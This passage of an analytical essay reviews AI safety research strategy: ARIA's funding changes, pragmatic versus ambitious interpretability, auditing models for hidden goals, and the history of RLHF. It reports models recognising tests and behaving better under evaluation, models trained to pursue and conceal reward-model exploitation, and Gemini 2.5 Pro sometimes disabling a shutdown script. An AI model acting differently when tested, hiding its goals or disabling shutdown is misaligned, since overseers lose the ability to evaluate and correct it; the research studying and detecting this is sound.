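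However, the tools lost their main customer. Under the 2025 timetable, the machine-learning organisation would have approved the software's requirements in May 2026 and taken over its maintenance in 2027. The tools can only be a stepping stone if somebody builds on them, and the original plan named who would. Ammann now lists the tools' maintenance and governance after the programme ends as unsettled.

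The programme has also become more dependent on alignment research elsewhere. Dalrymple had hoped that gatekeepers would let people use AI systems that nobody would otherwise trust. Ammann's approach does not require blind trust in AI systems, but she acknowledges that its value depends on how aligned and reliable they are. She asks whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

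### Redirected money or an easier target

A defender of ARIA can point to how it redirected the £18 million. Ammann writes that the agency moved the money to the tools, which contain most of the remaining hard science, and ARIA left the tool builders' existing contracts unchanged. A less flexible funder might have awarded the grant because it had announced it, then paid a new organisation for two years to compete with companies hundreds of times its size. DARPA made the opposite choice to ARIA's in Strategic Computing's 1986 budget crisis, when it cut the order for research vehicles and kept Martin Marietta's demonstrations going.

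The figures do not entirely support this account. The £18 million, the earlier £14.2 million for software and interfaces, the £5.4 million for pilots and the £20 million for cybersecurity add up to £57.6 million, which would leave an implausible £1.4 million of the budget for 22 theory projects and everything else. Either some of these sums overlap or ARIA spent less than planned on some of them. Funding for applications more clearly grew, from the £14 million or so that ARIA originally intended to about £25 million for the pilots and the cybersecurity call together.

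The new applications are also closer to what people already know how to do. In its 2024 call, ARIA set verified software aside because AI researchers already saw it as "possible and valuable", and the agency exists to change what people think is possible. Less than two years later, ARIA chose the same kind of software as its main demonstration. Dalrymple's reasons included faster feedback and the need to have an effect sooner. He also cited HACMS, a DARPA programme that had shown a decade earlier that verified software could resist attack. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. The 2026 call excludes projects that only build tools, so every team must produce a working security component.

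ARIA answers that verification was possible but far too slow. The seL4 microkernel, the core of a secure operating system, has 9,300 lines of code and took about 27 person-years to verify, about 340 lines per person-year. If AI can make verification many times faster, security software could improve on a scale that HACMS never attempted. The need is also urgent because AI is making attacks cheaper. This is a good argument for the cybersecurity work as a fallback, because it would have large benefits even if no one ever proves an advanced AI system safe.

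It could still help with the hard goal. The attacking team will look for flaws in the specification, its assumptions and the code, so it will test whether a system proved to meet its specification is actually secure. Few other parts of the programme would provide such direct evidence about the gap between what people write down and what they want. But ARIA chose a field where that gap is unusually small. It counts only attacks that work by sending data to a system, and leaves out those that rely on deceived employees, badly configured systems or compromised suppliers. It estimates that the included attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. For an AI system that deals with people, the equivalent of a deceived employee might be most of the problem.

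Demonstrations do not seem to have displaced the original strategy. ARIA abandoned it because AI was advancing faster than expected and international agreement looked less likely, and no grid project had taken staff or money from it. The fixed end date affected what replaced it, though. In May 2026, a director who wanted results by the end of 2027 had about 18 months left, and so had good reason to prefer software, which teams can test in weeks, to a grid project, which needs a grid operator's consent. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ARIA itself, which naturally describes the change as a success of its management.

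The change may also affect how researchers respond to ARIA in future. Several groups had spent months planning an organisation that ARIA then decided not to fund, and the pilot teams lost the second round they had been working towards. ARIA honoured the contracts it had signed, and the change did not penalise failure, since no team had missed a target. But in Manso's model, people who expect a funder to change course choose work that produces results quickly. An agency that redirects money this readily may need to make longer commitments to the researchers working on its hardest problems.

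Ammann intends to return to physical systems as the tools improve, and may hold another call for applications in 2027. A team funded through that call would have less than a year before the programme ended.

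## Interpretability research and the use of proxy tasks

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of its plan because it expected AI companies to do much of the work anyway. In the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the hard goal of reverse-engineering whole neural networks because it was disappointed with the results. Reaching that goal would have meant working out the calculations inside a trained network completely enough to explain what it does. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the team explained that it now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on tasks it can carry out with today's models.

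Reverse-engineering had run into several obstacles. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns of activity, so a single part seldom has a single meaning. When researchers disable one part to study it, other parts may compensate. The newest models also write out long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which are hard to analyse with older methods. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they were in a test. By the time of a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had already moved from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

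The team accepts that "in a strictly technical sense" it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making advanced AI safe. It denies that it had to prove its usefulness to Google. If that denial is accurate, this is not a simple case of crowding out, because no funder rewarded the team for easier work. The team had tried the hard goal, decided that another route was better, and called on other researchers to join it.

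### North Stars and proxy tasks

The team's method pairs a North Star with a proxy task. A North Star is a stepping-stone goal that would bring the world closer to handling advanced AI safely, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. A proxy task is something researchers can attempt now, with an objective result, that tracks progress towards the North Star. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda says the proxy task helps researchers find out whether their insights are true, and the North Star helps them choose insights that are useful.

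To judge a proxy task, a researcher should imagine succeeding at it and ask whether that success would change their mind about how much progress they had made on the real goal. If it wouldn't, they need a different task.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its usual alignment tests before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a "steering vector", a direction in that activity that represented being in a test. When they subtracted this vector as the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

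Success here should change someone's mind a little, because it shows that researchers can partly suppress test awareness in one real model, and Google DeepMind thinks such models are among the best available stand-ins for future ones. But the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour. If so, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour rather than revealed it. The team doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check.

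Some problems have no good proxy yet. Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and the team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important. But it doesn't know what these models will look like, so it usually recommends waiting for better proxies. This is sensible for one team with limited time, but if the whole field followed the advice, nobody would work on important problems while they remained hard to test. A commenter suggested an exception for people who can explain both why a proxy is hard to find and why the work is worthwhile without one. The reply was that this seemed reasonable but was "a high bar".

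### A year of sparse autoencoders

The team's strongest evidence for proxy tasks comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which occupied it for much of 2024. At each stage of its calculation, a network holds a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of simpler patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

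Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed pattern, or feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on a given input. There may be many thousands of features, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input. Researchers look at which texts activate a feature and try to give it a label, such as "legal language". If this worked perfectly, they could read a network's activity as a short list of concepts.

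Researchers scored autoencoders on how few features they used and how well the original network still performed when it ran on the reconstruction instead of its real activations. Google DeepMind found designs that improved the trade-off between these scores. A perfect reconstruction would have been very informative, but nobody expected one, and the team could not say how small the error had to be or what a given improvement would allow anyone to do. Larger autoencoders also picked up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so that error was not just noise.

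Practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a detector built from a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows any facts about a person or place. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the field's effort on them.

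The reconstruction score was also a measurable target, so this case doesn't show that measurement works better than curiosity. The team had spent months improving a score that would have failed the team's own test for a proxy. But the conclusion depends on hindsight, and nobody knows what the team would have learned in 2024 if it had used practical tasks from the start.

A later result supports their complaint about missing comparisons. Researchers turned to autoencoders partly because they thought single neurons were too hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, finds that the neurons in one main type of layer describe a network's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Comparing autoencoders with plain neurons early on might have saved some of the effort spent on them.

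### Searching for a hidden goal

Proxy tasks can test understanding as well as practical usefulness. In a 2025 experiment that Google DeepMind praises, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this when questioned. They then asked four teams who did not know the goal to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

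This task has a clear right answer, because the researchers put the goal in the model, and finding it seems to require some insight into the model. The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. But the task was easier than the real problem in one important way, because a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, and some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Google DeepMind doubts that such a search would work on a model whose goal had developed by accident.

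AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues took 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained each into a model in four ways, which gave them 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

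With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It used a second AI to write varied openings, which the model continued as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, but they helped in particular cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation. On a version that was relatively easy to audit, the investigator found this in one of 16 attempts by conversation, eight with an autoencoder and 15 with the plain-text tool.

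The ranking of tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The plain-text tool did best on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, roughly as one would expect, since it gets a model to produce documents. On models that had learned from examples and were then trained most strongly against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine out of twelve lowered it. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a future system that hides its goals, so a laboratory that chose its tools by the average score would be relying on the benchmark's mix of models.

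### When success on the proxy does not carry over

Proxy tasks can drift away from the goal, an objection Google DeepMind also raises, citing Goodhart's law. A lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a test set and miss strategic deception completely. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways the proxy and the goal could diverge, test on different data, and replace the proxy when it stops being informative.

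The best evidence of such drift comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tested three tools on odd behaviours that had arisen naturally. All three had previously helped investigators find implanted behaviours. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two used language models to describe a network's activations or answer questions about them.

In one example, Google's model Gemma explained a short program with a function that picks a random number. When the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", Gemma misstated the range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the names had evidently caused it. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation and collected many prompt changes that had either a large effect on a behaviour or hardly any.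 They then asked another AI model to predict which changes would matter, first from the conversation alone and then with one of the tools.

None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies. Another model adjusted the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but that didn't help either.

Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Training a model to have a secret often leaves traces of a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can find the secret by looking for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural mistake, by contrast, is usually already visible in the prompt. The investigator needs to know which part of the prompt caused the mistake, and the tools rarely provide this. When a change did matter, one tool's descriptions explicitly stated the cause only 0.6 per cent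 of the time.

After this result, success at finding hidden goals deserves less weight as evidence of progress towards explaining what models do, though a researcher could reasonably have counted it as progress before. The new test is also a proxy, because anyone who can edit a prompt can see what happens without a tool to predict it. The tools matter most for questions that nobody can check in this way, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested affected its behaviour. Failure on the easier questions suggests that the tools will also fail on the harder ones, but doesn't prove it.

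The episode also counts partly in favour of proxy tasks. Marks, who had led the original hidden-goal experiment, supervised the study that exposed its limits, so researchers using this approach did look for drift and found it. They could do so because they can check the behaviour of present models against a right answer. If a future model hides its goals well, researchers may have no second test to show that the first was misleading.

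Researchers disagree about where to look for better proxies. Google DeepMind prefers to study natural behaviour in real models and is wary of models deliberately given faults, because they may have quirks that real ones lack. One commenter on its post argued for the opposite priority, because some methods of extracting secrets work only when a model is not on guard against them. Today's models are not, but a future model probably would be, so a model deliberately trained to be on guard could be a better proxy even though it is artificial. Karvonen and colleagues' result favours natural behaviour for research on explanations, but it is little evidence about models that resist investigation.

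### Measuring usefulness and measuring understanding

Proxy tasks might also displace the original goal even if they remain accurate. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), argues that understanding a model and improving a result are separate achievements, and that a field that rewards both will end up counting only the result. Methods that look inside a network take more work than prompting but are compared with it on the same tasks, so the research that survives will be whatever performs best on those tasks, even if it doesn't explain how the model works.

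Google DeepMind argues that researchers should begin with the simplest method and should not assume that looking inside a network is more rigorous. In one experiment, its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and learned that moving on to the next one would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers explained the behavior without examining the network's internals. The model's written reasoning showed that it was trying to reconcile two conflicting instructions, and when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

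This shows that a practical test can produce understanding, but it does not fully answer the objection. Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model writes it down honestly. In AuditBench, methods based on prompting performed best on average but lost most of their advantage on the models that were hardest to audit. Methods that examined internals did no better on those models, so the benchmark gives no reason to switch to them now. But if people stop developing internals-based methods because they perform worse on today's models, those methods will not be ready when prompting stops working.

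Google DeepMind still values tools such as autoencoders for suggesting ideas that researchers would not otherwise have had. That benefit is also in some doubt. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which one of the newer tools had helped explain a model's strange behaviour. In each case, an AI model could guess the explanation from a description of the behaviour alone.

### Two-week checks and open-ended research

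The team advises people who explore without a proxy task to set a time limit, and aims for two weeks in its own work. At the end, they should look for a task that would confirm what they have learned. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once before moving on. Critics object that the most important discoveries often come from long, undirected work, which this rule would cut short.

The team replies, "We think this might be true!" Its members disagree about how much undirected research there should be, but they accept that some of the field should do it. They describe the limit as a point to decide whether to continue, not an automatic end. A group can also spend two weeks on one approach to a difficult problem and then try another. As with the reviews discussed earlier, this saves effort only if good projects show more promise after two weeks than hopeless ones do.

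Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic instead starts with a question or a strange behaviour and tries whatever seems interesting until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. One project began with the vague question of what the "assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the network's activity that seemed to represent the character. They could ask only after that whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for a proxy task. A strict limit of two weeks, with one two-week extension, might have ended it too early.

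The work on Sonnet 4.5 also started from curiosity about what would happen if the model believed it was in real use. So the researchers behind Google DeepMind's leading example of a proxy task did not start with one. Google DeepMind replies that most researchers should not copy the methods of Lindsey's team, because that team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, in which there is a lot to discover. That may be right, but it means the case for proxy tasks is weakest for the people most likely to make a major discovery.

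The computer scientist David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) defends open-ended work with a story about Galileo. Craftsmen near Venice had learned to make lenses for spectacles. Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal distant ships, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, without any practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

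The story also fits a hedged agenda well. The lenses came from practical work and the money came from a demonstration, but to make the discovery, Galileo had to look at something other than what his funders wanted to see. After a reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, Bau agreed and added that Galileo had long been interested in whether the Earth goes round the Sun. A question with no practical use can still give research a direction. We can't tell from the story how often this works, because the people who looked at something else and found nothing are mostly forgotten.

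In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, the researcher Richard Ngo objects more broadly to choosing research by asking how it will have an impact, what one's comparative advantage is and whether it will pay off within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Ngo fears that people who reason this way will avoid the open-ended questions that lead to deep discoveries. He also worries about where proxy tasks lead in practice. Work on stopping models from behaving differently in tests might begin as an attempt to fix the models and end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

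In the discussion that followed, one commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, and that these could greatly reduce the danger from AI even if nobody fully understands intelligence. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the research that made AI dangerous. Ngo clarified that he does not think everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thinks that practical fixes reduce risk only if we are lucky, and that some could do harm.

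Neither side has much evidence about how many people do each kind of work. The Google DeepMind team believes that most interpretability researchers already prefer curiosity-driven science, so it thinks the next researcher to choose should probably be more practical. But it finds it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. If the team has misjudged the balance, its advice could leave too few people on the hard goal, which it says some should keep pursuing.

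### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after Nanda's talk, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of the goal that Google DeepMind had given up. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares practical methods to finding a fault in a program by printing a few values at a time. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which lets the programmer watch the whole calculation and notice mistaken assumptions. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to know when a new kind of model will break it.

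Gao does not defend research without feedback. He argues that work on full understanding has good measures of its own, including these two:

- Researchers explain in words when a feature should be active, then replace its real activity with the activity that the explanation predicts. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.
- Researchers identify a circuit, which is the set of parts that carries out a particular task, and replace activity that their account treats as irrelevant. If the account is complete, the network should still behave in the same way.

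The strictest versions of these tests give every existing method a score of zero. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve before it needs to worry about exhausting its measures. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the ambitious goal has no standard of success. But a test that every method fails completely can't show which method is better, so researchers have to use weaker tests, which can mislead them. Gao also notes that a result that passes a stricter test often looks no more impressive than an earlier one that passed an easier test, so researchers have little incentive to do the extra work. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

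Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become smaller. In 2022, researchers studied how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, even though it left out much of the network. Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

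Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, achieved this by forcing most of a model's weights (the strengths of the connections between its parts) to be zero during training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed as many parts as they could while the rest still performed a chosen task. The result was often simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. The comparison with 2022 is imperfect because the earlier researchers were explaining an existing model, while Gao's team built new ones to be easy to explain. Gao acknowledges this but expects that the methods can be extended to existing models.

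The first comment on Gao's post questions what full understanding would mean. If one person has to be able to answer any question about a model, the goal looks impossible, because a model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind. Unlimited time for each question wouldn't solve this, since the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. A more modest aim would be explanations that are more reliable than those from practical methods. The commenter doubts that even this is feasible when parts of a network can take over each other's functions, and asks why it would still count as ambitious. The commenter still wants most of this research to continue, partly because it may apply to very different future systems.

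This criticism gives convincing grounds to doubt that research can reach full understanding, but not to stop working toward it. Gao himself says full understanding may be impossible, and an unreachable goal can still guide research. The more serious difficulty is that researchers need to know whether a simpler explanation is also truer.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Jacob Drori tested this on the sparse circuits in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (early 2026). The paper mostly confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits, and that these look easy to interpret, but some of the circuits did not match what the original model was doing.

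In one task the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the right pronoun is "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people were of opposite sexes. This allowed a shortcut of looking at the second name and choosing the pronoun for the opposite sex. The original model could not have been relying on the shortcut, because it was also right 81 per cent of the time when both people were of the same sex. Yet many of the searches found a circuit that used only the shortcut and so got those sentences wrong.

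Drori also tried a nonsensical task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this. The search still produced a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for a sensible task with the same names had about 10 parts. Removing enough parts can evidently create a mechanism that was not there before.

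Drori ran into a small case of Goodhart's law during the project. Researchers can remove a part of a model by setting its activity to zero or to its average value. Zero gave smaller circuits for the same accuracy, so Drori adopted it early on. In hindsight, averages might have given a truer picture, though the circuits would have had about 100 parts for a very simple task. Gao and colleagues had used averages, so their circuits may be less affected. Drori blames the problem on the method of removing parts and draws no conclusion about whether training sparse models is a good idea.

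Other tools for tracing circuits have similar problems. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, another 2026 conference paper, examines a popular tool on a toy model whose workings the researchers already knew. The tool could describe a calculation done in several steps, one after another, as a sum of single steps. This description matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model had produced it. Measures internal to interpretability can therefore fail to track the goal, just as practical tasks can, so researchers who aim for full understanding still have to choose good proxies.

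Work on the ambitious goal has continued. In 2025 Gao wrote that neurons and connections picked at random from a sparse model were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) is more encouraging, concluding that single weights in such models seem understandable.

Size is still a serious limit. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a forum summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao adds that such models are extremely expensive to train and run, so developers will probably never use the method to train their most capable systems directly. He hopes instead that fully understanding a small model would help researchers understand a larger one, but nobody has yet shown that it does. *Sparse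 Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) looks for circuits in ordinary models without training a sparse one first.

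## Human-feedback training as a first step towards overseeing stronger systems

It is too early to tell whether proxy tasks will help interpretability, but reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a much longer record as the demonstrable part of a hedged agenda. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI took it up in 2017 as a first step towards overseeing systems more capable than people. By the end of 2022 OpenAI had used it to train ChatGPT, and in 2026 alignment researchers were still arguing about whether that success had helped or hurt work on the harder goal.

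### Training a model on people's choices

RLHF turns people's opinions of a model's answers into a training signal:

- The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
- From many such choices, researchers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual version, an answer that scores d points more than another has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of being the one a person prefers. A lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent.
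- The researchers then train the original model to write answers that score highly.

Human-feedback training depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. Someone who can't follow a long proof will choose one that looks right, so the model will learn to write proofs that look right, whether or not they are correct. The hard goal was therefore scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them judge work they could not judge alone. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) divides this into two problems, training a model to do something people can't do themselves and checking that the trained model is doing it.

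By about 2018, researchers had proposed three ways to oversee stronger systems. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question among several AI assistants and combines their answers, and the next model learns to imitate the whole team. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. In Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling, people train AI assistants to help them evaluate the next, more capable system.

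Debate has the most developed theory. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the problem, a judge with limited computing power can in principle settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But a proof that a judge can certify a right answer doesn't establish how to train a model to find one, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that theorists should make learning their central concern.

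### Why Christiano began with the simple method

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he expected RLHF to run into trouble because the consequences of a model's actions would become too hard for people to judge, and because a model might behave well until it could do serious harm. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that human judgements were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in these later problems. He worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

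The case for RLHF combines three of the claims that defenders make for a demonstrable goal. RLHF was a step towards debate and recursive reward modelling, which also need a model to learn from expensive human judgements. It was a test, because researchers could build it and see which of the predicted failures occurred. It was also meant to persuade, since few people will work on fixing a problem that nobody has seen. Christiano had considered using artificial feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would be more compelling.

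For the harder half of the agenda, Christiano hoped to apply RLHF to language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a prototype of amplification by about the end of that year. He says both estimates were about two and a half times too optimistic. Irving joined in 2017, intending to start with RLHF and go on to debate. He led a larger team that finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which improved RLHF until it seemed ready for products. Some members left to form a separate product team, while others began to study tasks in which people needed an AI's help with part of the work. Christiano left in 2021 to return to theory.

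### From research project to product

The product work succeeded quickly. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback, to those from GPT-3, even though InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Feedback apparently helped users more than making the model over a hundred times larger.

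Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, traces the method through three companies. OpenAI made ChatGPT by combining InstructGPT's techniques with code from WebGPT, an earlier system that could search the internet. Researchers at DeepMind, where Irving had moved, used RLHF to train Sparrow, a dialogue model that was important for the later Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected the method to be too simple to work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic's first paper presented its work on a general language assistant as a direct attempt at alignment, and the company later trained such an assistant with RLHF.

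### Ngo's case against the hedge

Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, so his history is partly first-hand, and he criticises his own conduct harshly. But outsiders can't check his judgements about colleagues' motives. After readers produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed publishing a paper, he withdrew his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold it back.

Ngo first argues that the demonstrable half advanced capabilities. The companies needed RLHF to turn language models into products, and ChatGPT's success drew many billions of dollars into AI. In Ngo's account, alignment also became a reason to build larger models. Irving recalled that the team had struggled to get models to follow instructions and decided to make the models stronger. Amodei argued that researchers needed a model capable enough to discuss human values. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed scaling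 up for this reason.

Ngo's second premise is that, "to a first approximation," work on the hard goal "never came." He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI and says that neither got very far. At Anthropic, he argues, researchers handed more and more of the judging to AI models instead of developing principled ways for people to verify those judgments.

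The third premise is that loose reasoning about impact let almost any work count as alignment. Ngo recalls hearing WebGPT described as an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. He is especially critical of arguments about an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that could cause a sudden jump if developers put them off. People used these arguments to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit the pace. If researchers find a reason to speed up every input, nothing remains to limit it.

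Ngo concludes that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend should not be trusted with great power, and he criticizes the alignment community for failing to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because a weak argument can be sincere. One reply is that the overhang argument is consistent with dangerous systems arriving sooner. The claim is that progress would be slower once they were close, when there is most to learn from them, because there would be less computing power left to exploit. That claim could be true even if some people adopted the argument because it suited them. But it is nearly impossible to refute, so a funder should be reluctant to rely on it.

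### How much did RLHF speed things up?

Christiano had answered much of this three years earlier. He argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples written by people, worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that companies would have increasingly adopted RLHF anyway. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, or a few days in total.

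A commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The commenter put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment and attributed most of it to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to OpenAI's decisions to train ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and to make it easy for many more people to use. He added that the public had not realised how good language models already were. The commenter was counting total investment in AI at $200–500 billion a year. On that basis, Christiano accepted an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, and he estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the money would do more harm than that, because much of it would go directly towards general-purpose AI.

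These are guesses from early 2023, one of them by a person defending his own work, and investment has since grown enormously. Better evidence would compare RLHF with the next best method, and the available comparisons are poor:

- Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano's view of imitation. He adds in brackets that the larger model had itself learned from written examples, but the sentence he quotes mentions only GPT-3. If it was the plain GPT-3, the result doesn't separate the two methods, because InstructGPT had learned from examples as well as from feedback. Ngo also concedes that training on raters' preferences may have inflated the result.
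- OpenAI released one version of GPT-3 trained without reinforcement learning and a later one trained with it. Christiano describes the difference as real but modest. However, the earlier version had learned from answers that people rated highly, and the later one may have had better data.
- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so erratically in early 2023 that critics took it as proof that a chatbot needs RLHF. The belief that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF rested partly on an outsider's guess.

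RLHF was clearly useful to the companies, but nobody has measured how much later ChatGPT would have appeared without the alignment researchers. Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is a fair answer, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. A defender can't argue that the chatbots were inevitable and also claim full credit for the foundation that RLHF provided for later research.

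### What the replies add

The most substantial reply to Ngo comes from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team. He accepts a good deal of the argument. He says he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, so if those choices made things worse, he should change what he works on. But he thinks Ngo has counted the harms without seriously estimating the benefits.

Marks considers RLHF the right first step on scientific grounds. If researchers had gone straight to debate and the resulting model had behaved well, they could not have told whether debate had helped or whether any training on human judgements would have done as much. He also expects almost any progress on alignment to make AI more profitable, because many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. A commercial benefit therefore doesn't prove that the research was really capabilities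 work.

He also argues that things could be much worse now. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, they reason in words that people can read, and they are somewhat useful for tasks with no automatic score. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck. Neither can show what models would have been like without RLHF.

A reader pointed out to Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of this style of research, had praised the team's follow-up paper on summarising text. The team had deliberately trained models harder and harder against the reward model and measured when the results stopped improving. This was an early experiment on Goodhart's law in language models, which required a working reward model. Ngo said the praise moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

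Other replies suggest ways to tell the two kinds of research apart. *Safetywashing* reports that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested, including benchmarks of human preference, correlated closely with general capabilities. It recommends that researchers publish a benchmark's correlation with capabilities instead of arguing in words that the benchmark is relevant. A high correlation suggests that developers would improve the score anyway, which weakens the case for spending scarce alignment funding on it, though the score may still matter.

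Christiano would probably accept part of this. He wrote in 2023 that nobody should assume that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He also conceded that if training on human evaluations could never work for very capable systems, most of the benefits he claimed would not be real.

### Whether the next step came

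By late 2026, researchers had done considerably more work on scalable oversight than Ngo's "never came" suggests. The largest recent test with people is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. In the main debate experiment, participants chose before and after reading a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI expert argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

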